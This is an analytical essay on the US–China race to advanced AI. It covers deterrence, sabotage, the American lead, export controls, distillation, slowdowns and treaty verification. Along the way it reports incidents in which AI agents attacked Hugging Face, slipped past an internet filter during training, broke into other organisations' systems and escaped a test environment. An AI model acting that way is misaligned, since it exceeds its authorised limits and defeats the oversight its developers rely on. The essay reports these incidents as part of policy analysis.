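An attack to stop an American project would have to come before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could target data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They see three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of such an attack: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. The necessary data centres are probably too large to hide. A rival that thinks it can win has less reason to attack, but the race is then close, which is when developers have most reason to cut corners.

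The United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a rival might still attack in the hope that the conflict would stay limited. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance of permanently losing their independence if they did nothing, and thought an attack would cut this to 10% but carry a 20% chance of nuclear war. If they considered nuclear war and permanent subjugation equally bad, they would prefer to attack. American writers who promise lasting superiority make subjugation look more likely if China does nothing. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which recalls the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

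History gives some reason to doubt that a government would attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, and decided against it. China might be more tempted to attack chip supplies, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and an attack there could do great damage to American AI without hitting American territory.

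Sabotage is less drastic and therefore more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. With only one round, the model can't account for reputation or retaliation, which often restrain real governments.

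A race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to stop the leader. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computer systems. A government might fire first in a crisis if it feared that a superintelligence could destroy its nuclear arsenal, though Fearon may be right that even a superintelligence couldn't do this reliably. Countries that are falling behind may be tempted to let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

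### Whether China is racing

The best strategy in the models depends on what the rival is doing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and companies gave away many of their best models, which would be odd in a race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its spending supported the view that it was racing to AGI.

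Tan, by contrast, sees evidence that both the United States and China are cutting the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety work takes, to move as fast as possible. The two views are easier to reconcile if companies are racing but the Chinese government isn't. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba is aiming for superintelligence, but neither goal amounts to a national programme.

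The Chinese government seems more interested in using AI widely. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be concentrating on adoption while the United States concentrates on frontier models. The AI Plus plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets concern how many people and businesses use AI. Xi's remarks about losing control of AI in July 2026 also suggest that the leadership isn't thinking only about speed, but they are weak evidence because American executives have warned about the same danger while building more powerful models.

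By October 2026, some of the evidence that China was not racing had weakened, because Chinese companies had begun to keep their best models private. Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing. Its restraint may partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips. If so, it could end when the shortage does. The evidence is therefore a better guide to China's current behavior than to what it would do with enough chips.

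Many Americans nevertheless talk as though a race were certain. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which treats technology companies and executives as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Transformer's history of lobbying gives examples of companies using the race argument as far back as 2018. Mark Zuckerberg was still using it in August 2026, when his essay on the future of AI recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta.

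American companies warn that China is racing them to advanced AI, and acting on that belief could make it true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the United States raced, Chinese leaders would conclude that mutual restraint was hopeless and that they had to race too to avoid being dominated.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which many supporters of an AI race use as their model, began partly because of a mistaken belief about a rival. In 1939 scientists in the United States had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb, because chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, the year the American project started in earnest, German officials decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb.

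The Americans did not learn that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given what the scientists knew in 1939. Continuing at full speed after November 1944 needed a different justification, which American leaders had in the war with Japan. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when they discover that they are far apart in the race. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down, because by then it had other purposes and great momentum.

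The same could happen with AI. Proof that China wasn't racing would remove an argument for the US to move fast, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another for customers and investors. They can, however, judge their Chinese competitors more easily than the Americans could judge German physicists, because Chinese companies publish papers and sell access to their models.

### If only one side slows down

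Supporters of racing reply that if one country holds back, it may only hand the lead to the other. Tan explains why waiting can look pointless to a country, even though investors often gain by delaying a risky, irreversible decision because they learn more in the meantime. If ruin is equally likely whoever reaches AGI first, a country that waits is no safer from ruin and may also lose the race. This reasoning assumes that the country's choice doesn't affect how fast or how carelessly its rival proceeds.

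The worked example shows how much the choice to race depends on that assumption. Suppose a race by either side raises the chance of losing control to 30%, and a side that races alone raises its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. The expected value for the world is 0.592 if neither races, 0.574 if only the United States does, 0.518 if both do and 0.462 if only China does. If American behaviour had no influence on China, the United States should hold back only if the chance of China racing were below about 24%. If an American race were certain to provoke a Chinese one, the United States should hold back as long as the chance of China racing anyway were below about 57%.

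People who agree about China's present aims can therefore still disagree about what the United States should do. If they think China will race regardless, they have a good reason to want the United States to race too, at least if a second racing country adds little danger. But they have a good reason to oppose starting a race if they think China is mainly reacting to American behaviour.

In "Racing Toward Clarity" (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable by shortening the period in which nobody knows who is close to AGI or what it will be able to do. During that period, governments may misjudge one another and start a war.

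Whether developing AI faster makes it more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Bostrom distinguishes dangers that accumulate for as long as a situation lasts from those that come with a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Speed reduces the first kind by ending the situation sooner, but it can make the second kind worse by leaving less time to prepare.

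If the ambiguous period carried a 1% risk of war each month, shortening it from 24 months to 12 would reduce the total risk from about 21% to 11%. That reduction is comparable to the ten percentage points that racing adds to the chance of losing control in the worked example. But if the race made each month twice as dangerous, the risk over 12 months would again be about 21%, and the countries would have given up a year of safety research without reducing the risk of war.

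The arrival of AGI might not end the ambiguity either. A government that announced it had AGI would still have to convince its rivals of what the system could and couldn't do, but it would have good military reasons to keep that secret.

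## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

Some people who accept that haste is dangerous still want their own side in front, because a leader has time to slow down. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, the argument goes, American developers can spend up to seven months on testing and alignment and still be first. In the worked example, racing was easily the better choice once A used its lead to cut its own chance of losing control to 15%. Whether anyone can do this depends on how long the lead is, how much of it each month of caution uses up, and whether leaders slow down when they have the chance.

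### What Amodei wants the time for

In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies improve their models more slowly, without halting training. They would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided researchers used the time to advance alignment. The public would also have longer to debate how to use the technology.

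He thinks the time is needed soon. He worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei doesn't say how much the risk would fall. If two years of work left a 20% chance of losing control, the curve Tan assumes for safety research implies that six more months would reduce it to about 13%, and twelve more months to about 9%. The true figures could be better if researchers learn more from current models than they did from older ones, or much worse if alignment needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

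Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead, but he also says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice that lead. This is possible only if China slows down as well, if the lead grows, or if a month of American caution shortens the lead by less than a month. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would be long enough for the slowdown he wants, but nobody has such a lead now.

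### How far ahead the United States is

The usual estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and measured how long ago an American model had first exceeded it. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The analysis covers models released up to December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the gap was about eight months.

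Other estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in June that the lead was six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that it had largely disappeared. The national security publication War on the Rocks cites Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer. A small gap in scores is compatible with a seven-month lead, because people can like two models' answers almost equally even if one model reached that standard months earlier.

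Release dates can also understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates a model from its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies release theirs sooner, so the American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest. Its headline estimate of six to seven months doesn't include those two months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published estimates nearly always give the backward-looking gap because it requires no forecast. But a government deciding how long its companies can pause needs the forward-looking gap, which depends on how many chips China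 gets and how much China's own AI speeds up its research.

Existing forecasts of the lead are close to its past average. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy such a model widely by then. The end of 2026 is about eight months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners.

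IFP gives a single lag of eight months for "Chinese and open-weight" models, but the gap between open and closed models is a different measure from the gap between countries. The first shows how soon anyone can download a capability, which matters for defending hospitals and power grids against criminals. The second shows how soon a Chinese company or the Chinese state could have it. Epoch AI found the two gaps very similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed. The more Chinese companies keep their best models private, the more the open–closed gap will overstate the American lead.

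### What the computing power is worth

China might be much further behind if it had no American models to learn from. A December 2026 ChinaTalk article puts this larger gap at 13 to 14 months, relying mainly on an estimate by IFP. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation from American models shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed.

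IFP's own report on automated AI research reaches a similar result from different numbers. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power and a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. It attributes the tenfold figure to forthcoming work and the seven months to an estimate from the American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation. The estimate in ChinaTalk's article also rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. So the observed lead of roughly seven months is fairly well supported, but how long it would be without distillation is an educated guess.

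Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary widely because they count different things.

- About 5 to 1 is the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of the world's high-end AI computing power, 74% and 14%. Just Security, a law and policy publication, takes these shares from a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025.
- Forethought's figure of 9 to 1 and IFP's of 10 to 1 compare the two countries as a whole.
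- Anthropic's figure of 11 to 1 is conditional. Anthropic cites a study that estimates what the ratio would be if the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to American chips.
- The 16 to 1 in ChinaTalk's article compares only the leading laboratories.

These differences have little effect on the estimated lead. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to a lead, a 16-fold advantage that produces a 13-month lead implies a little over three months per doubling. Ratios of 9, 10 and 11 would then all produce leads of between ten and 11.5 months. By the same rule, American companies that gave half their computing power to safety work would lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk makes this point in general terms and concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if computing power were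 limited.

Many safety measures require far less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues this about regulation. Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises the first piece's estimate as an increase of at most 1–2% in training costs. Losing 2% of its computing power would set a leader back about three days.

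### Export controls

The United States has a much larger advantage in making chips than in using them. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have only ten times as much to use as Chinese developers. It attributes the difference to four ways China gets access to this computing power. Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and has not done enough to stop smugglers. Foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese front companies in other countries. Chinese developers can also legally rent the best American chips through cloud services. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 this way, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

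IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over 100 to 1 and, together with action against distillation and theft, extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Looser controls could nearly eliminate it. Strange Loop Canon summarizes Astral Codex Ten's estimates as 30 to 1 with strict controls and 1.7 to 1 with weak ones. At about three months per doubling, those ratios correspond to leads of about 16 months and two and a half months. A decision about chip exports could therefore affect how much time American companies can devote to safety far more than any safety rule under discussion.

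### How much China gains by copying

Distillation is the best-documented way of catching up. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported that Chinese companies had attempted it. In the most detailed report, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges, and a campaign by Alibaba in September 2026 involved 151 million.

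The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation improved the models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that DeepSeek's recorded use was quite small and that the likely effects of the three campaigns varied widely. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, complains that Americans talk as if the whole country distills when Anthropic had accused only three companies. The later reports about Alibaba weaken that complaint but don't refute Chan's testimony.

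Chinese companies also learn from American ones in ways that no security measure can stop. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can read about promising techniques, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data at a much lower price a few months after it goes on sale. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months, even though DeepMind had published limited information about it.

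American companies have begun to resist distillation by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic claims, according to ChinaTalk, that early evidence shows the amount of data distillers obtain has fallen by 90–99%. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and most of the model's actions, and a competitor can train on those without the hidden reasoning. A discussion published by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, treats distillation as impossible to stop completely and recommends cutting Chinese companies off from the American computing power they need for the rest of training.

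### A six-month slowdown, worked twice

How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on whether China would keep advancing without new American models to copy. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its companies stop improving their best models for six months. If China kept advancing at its usual pace, the lead would fall to one month. Running at half speed for a year would shrink the lead by the same amount.

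A rival that advances independently makes a month's progress every month. After a six-month slowdown it is one month behind, and it stays one month behind when the Americans resume. If the slowdown had lasted eight months, the rival would have taken the lead.

Now suppose the rival can only copy, and reproduces each American model seven months after its release. At first it catches up just as fast, because it still has seven months of released models to copy. Then it runs out of models to copy and makes no progress until seven months after the Americans resume, by which time the old gap has returned.

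| Months since the slowdown began | Lead over an independent rival | Lead over a rival that only copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 9 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 13 | 1 month | 7 months |

A rival that only copies the leader can catch up during a long slowdown but cannot overtake it. China copies but also makes advances of its own. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, copying explains about half of China's catch-up, and Chinese companies would keep advancing during an American pause, though more slowly as the American models aged. MTS Live's *America First* similarly concludes that progress on open models elsewhere would probably slow if American companies coordinated a slower pace.

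In ChinaTalk's own six-month example, companies keep improving their models but wait six months longer to release each one. This delay looks even better for the United States. The independent rival would still be seven months behind the best private American model, and the copying rival would eventually fall 13 months behind it. The delay would also give testers time to examine the model and defenders time to patch software. But it would not slow development inside the companies, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. Delaying releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because unreleased models carried it out.

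Stopping the copying would lengthen the American lead, but each month of slowdown would then use up more of it. If American companies could end the copying altogether, China might fall 13 months behind, but its progress would no longer depend on theirs. A one-year pause would then leave the United States one month ahead, with no prospect of the gap reopening by itself.

China's dependence on American models may also fade without any American action. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is becoming able to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A slowdown that would lose little of the American lead while China relies on American models could lose much more of it a year or two later.

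### Slowing down while keeping pace

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that the United States would lose little by slowing down because its main advantage is in computing power. A research lead of a few months disappears during a pause, but the country still has its chips afterwards. Parrack has in mind something like a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, while they keep selling AI.

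A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, on Parrack's figures. This doesn't make its research 3.5 times as fast, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If both laboratories had equally capable AI, Parrack estimates that the American one's research would be about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29% of its computing power and use the other 71% for safety and security. It could also use 57%, twice as much as its rival has, and still advance 1.4 times as fast.

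This would be a very good trade, but the record since 2023 doesn't yet support it. A developer working 1.9 times as fast as an independent rival would gain almost 11 months on it every year. The American lead has instead varied between four and 14 months. Copying may have cancelled out the difference in speed, or extra computing power may have produced a fixed lead instead of a growing one, as the IFP estimate assumes. Parrack expects the speed advantage to increase as AI does more of the research. That may be right, but then the 1.9 figure is a forecast, and a company that slowed down today would be relying on it.

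Even if Chinese and American AI became equally capable, the United States could run far more of it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees and points out that a country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for other uses, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If three American laboratories each matched China's research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left. These ratios are reassuring about cyber defence and the economy, but not about dangers such as engineered viruses, where one successful attack could be disastrous.

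Theft is the most serious of several ways Parrack considers in which the argument could fail, because if a rival stole the best American model, the lead would be "functionally illusory". Parrack counts this in favour of slowing down, since laboratories need time to improve their security. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $277–345 million at full scale, which is little for companies of this size. But a model stolen at the start of a pause would still be the best in the world at the end, so the companies would have to improve their security before they slowed down or very soon afterwards.

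Another danger is that China pools its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. Assuming the leading American company had a quarter of the country's total, a national advantage of 9 to 1 would shrink to 2.25 to 1 against the Chinese project. By the square-root rule, the company would still do research 1.5 times as fast as that project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the United States would keep its lead in computing power through 2027 even if China centralised nearly all of its computing power and the United States centralised hardly any.

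Parrack also asks what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown. At a national ratio of 1.7 to 1, the same American company would have less than half as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project, and the Chinese project would be faster. The case for a unilateral slowdown is much weaker if the controls fail, and when the Americans decide to speed up, they can't take back the chips China has already bought.

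### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so there is a little evidence of how leaders behave. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

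OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new flagship.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking abilities. IFP says those abilities led the government to restrict the model's deployment, and Axios reported that in late June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After discovering that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

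These episodes show that frontier companies can stop for weeks without losing their position. They are weaker evidence that a company would deliberately use a lead to work on alignment. The training pauses followed accidents that had already embarrassed the companies, and OpenAI said it would resume once it had better safeguards, which takes less time than finding out why its models attacked anyone. All of the pauses were much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

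Parrack uses the same events to argue that a developer might lose no time by going slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier developer might have avoided these setbacks and reached the same point just as soon. This is a good argument for a slowdown of a month or two, but it supports a year-long one only if hurrying would cause much longer interruptions.

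### The gap between American companies

An American company that paused alone may fall behind its domestic competitors before Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close together that if one of them stopped for six months, it would probably fall to third place at home, while the United States would keep its lead over China. ChinaTalk doubts that customers whom American companies lost during a slowdown would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

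Anthropic argues that a close race with China would put pressure on companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. That is plausible, but American companies already put the same pressure on each other, and a longer lead over China would not remove it. Anthropic's current policy is to pause only if it has a significant lead, and a company with that policy has almost no room to pause while two competitors are days behind.

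One of the three could be months ahead with models it has not released. But it would have to treat its competitors as close unless it were sure of its lead, and if it were sure, it would have little reason to announce it.

For these reasons, the second step of Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since an agreement among the three leading producers to delay better products could look like a cartel. IFP recommends explicit legal protection even for the much more modest cooperation of sharing information about distillation attacks.

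In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP found the request vague and proposes a narrower version, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Companies could keep earning money from their current models during a slowdown, which would make the slowdown easier to accept.

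A rule that bound all the American companies equally would leave their order roughly the same, so none would have to give up its place to slow down. The main limit on how long they could take would then be the gap with China. Without such a rule, each company can delay only by the length of its own lead before a rival catches up, and that lead seems to be a matter of weeks.

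## How being first compares with cooperation and deterrence

China's progress is the main limit on how much American developers could slow down together, and an agreement with China could remove that limit. Asking whether the United States or China should be first leaves out this option and every other one in which nobody races. Racing is justified only if it is also better than the best of these alternatives.

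In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears for why America can't slow down AI development. On this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. The conclusion follows, but it depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and Thompson writes that many of the people in the AI industry who make this argument admit they aren't experts on China.

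A fair comparison also has to consider that the other side might win a race, refuse an agreement, or cheat on one. But a government can negotiate while its companies carry on as before, so failed talks do it little harm. It would lose more by slowing down because of a promise that the other side wasn't keeping.

### A verified mutual slowdown

Two governments could agree to limit how fast their companies develop more capable AI, or to stop short of AGI until they know how to control it. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying (verification) and to penalize cheating (enforcement). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the penalties for breaking the rules outweigh the burden of following them, a careful developer has an advantage over a careless one.

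The safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for slowing down in a series of lectures in November 2026. According to the introductory summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he thinks there would be something like a 50% chance of an AI takeover if AI were built as fast and as easily as possible. He would probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security and risk management to stop later if they have to. Christiano is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking only for himself.

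If he is right about the risk, a small improvement in safety is worth as much as a large increase in the chance of being first. With the worked example's values and a 50% chance of losing control, raising the American chance of being first from 60% to 80% would add 0.04 to the expected value. An agreement that cut the risk by five or six percentage points would add as much.

The usual objection to an agreement is that China would cheat. In the worked example, an agreement that halved the chance of losing control to 10% was worth 0.666, compared with 0.518 if both countries raced. Suppose China signs and then races in secret, raising the chance of losing control to 30% and its own chance of being first from 40% to 60%, or to 80% if secrecy helps it more. The table shows how likely cheating would have to be before an open race by both countries became the better choice.

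| Value of a controlled Chinese win | If cheating gives China a 60% chance of being first | If it gives China an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 34% |

Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control should therefore prefer a fairly leaky agreement to an open race. The agreement looks less attractive if the alternative is milder than a race. If neither country would race even without an agreement, the 73% falls to 36%.

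Inspectors don't have to discover a violation immediately. If a secret project needed six months to gain a dangerous advantage, and inspectors had a 20% chance of noticing it each month, they would miss it only about a quarter of the time. But discovering it helps only if the other side can do something about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage, since it could expect to end them after winning. The other country's threat to resume its own work at full speed is probably more convincing.

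### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and track where they go. Large data centres show up in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or just answering customers' questions.

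The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements without exposing a developer's secrets. Some rely on security features built into the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to get past all six. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, so governments that signed an agreement now would have to start with cruder methods.

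A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order (since revoked) required developers to report to the government, would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. That would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, about 360 chips would be enough after four years, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

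A limit on chips therefore gets weaker unless governments also lower it or restrict research. Scher and colleagues (2025) accept this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the caps harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see what researchers are thinking about, so enforcing a research ban would depend on interviews, informers and surveillance of scientists. Many people who support a cap on training would find such monitoring much harder to accept.

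Changes in how companies train models are also making monitoring harder. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. In that estimate, initial training on huge amounts of text falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while later training rises from about 5% to 55%. Much of this later training involves having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. From outside, this looks much like a model working for customers, and developers can spread the work over several sites.

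Chips are also becoming harder to count. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that Washington allows them to buy, as they try to build their own supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind. As they catch up, though, it will be harder to estimate China's computing power from American sales records, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories. An agreement is easier to verify while both countries still depend on the same few suppliers.

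Theft is another gap. A government that stole a model's weights would gain capability without any training run for inspectors to find.

### Common safety rules without a shared pace

Governments could also agree on rules for developing AI safely and leave each other free to go as fast as they like within them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest mandatory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous capabilities. They also list forms of cooperation that don't need a treaty, such as joint work on alignment techniques and preventing serious misuse.

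This requires much less trust than a slowdown, because a country that tests its models properly protects itself even if the other side cheats. The two countries already have some practical reasons to help each other. NDTV's *Explained* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. It also reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers have control problems too.

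Differences between the two systems make common rules harder to write. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has not proposed this and relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. The governments could still agree on what a model must not do in a test and let each country decide how to ensure that. But the rules would do little to reduce the pressure to reach advanced AI first, or to give safety research more time when progress is fast.

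### A joint international project

If the two countries built advanced AI together, neither could beat the other to it. They would pool chips and researchers, share control of the resulting models and stop comparable work elsewhere. This would require more trust than any other option, since each side would see the other's best methods and could leave with what it had learned. It would also concentrate power in one project, creating dangers for everyone outside it.

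The country leading the race to advanced AI has less reason to join a shared project than a follower does. Suppose each government values getting there first at 0.9, its rival getting there first at 0.5 and a joint project succeeding at 0.7, provided the AI stays under control, and values losing control at 0. Suppose also that the United States has a 60% chance of being first. If the chance of losing control is 20%, developing AI separately is worth 0.592 to the United States and 0.528 to China. A joint project with the same risk would be worth 0.56 to each, so China would want to join and the United States wouldn't. The United States would gain only if the joint project cut the risk to below about 15%.

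After the September summit, President Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Rival states have worked together on large scientific projects before. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. ITER is far behind its original schedule, but delay would matter less in an AI project meant to avoid haste, as long as no member was running a faster project at home. Still, ITER is weak evidence that the same countries could share an AI, because nobody expects it to give one member military dominance over the others.

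### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which is meant to prevent a race without a treaty. Each government would hold back from an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

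Deterrence of this kind works only if each side knows roughly what the other is building, can damage it, and believes that the other would strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that officials who don't understand the threat, or don't believe it, may push ahead and trigger the attack that the policy was meant to prevent.

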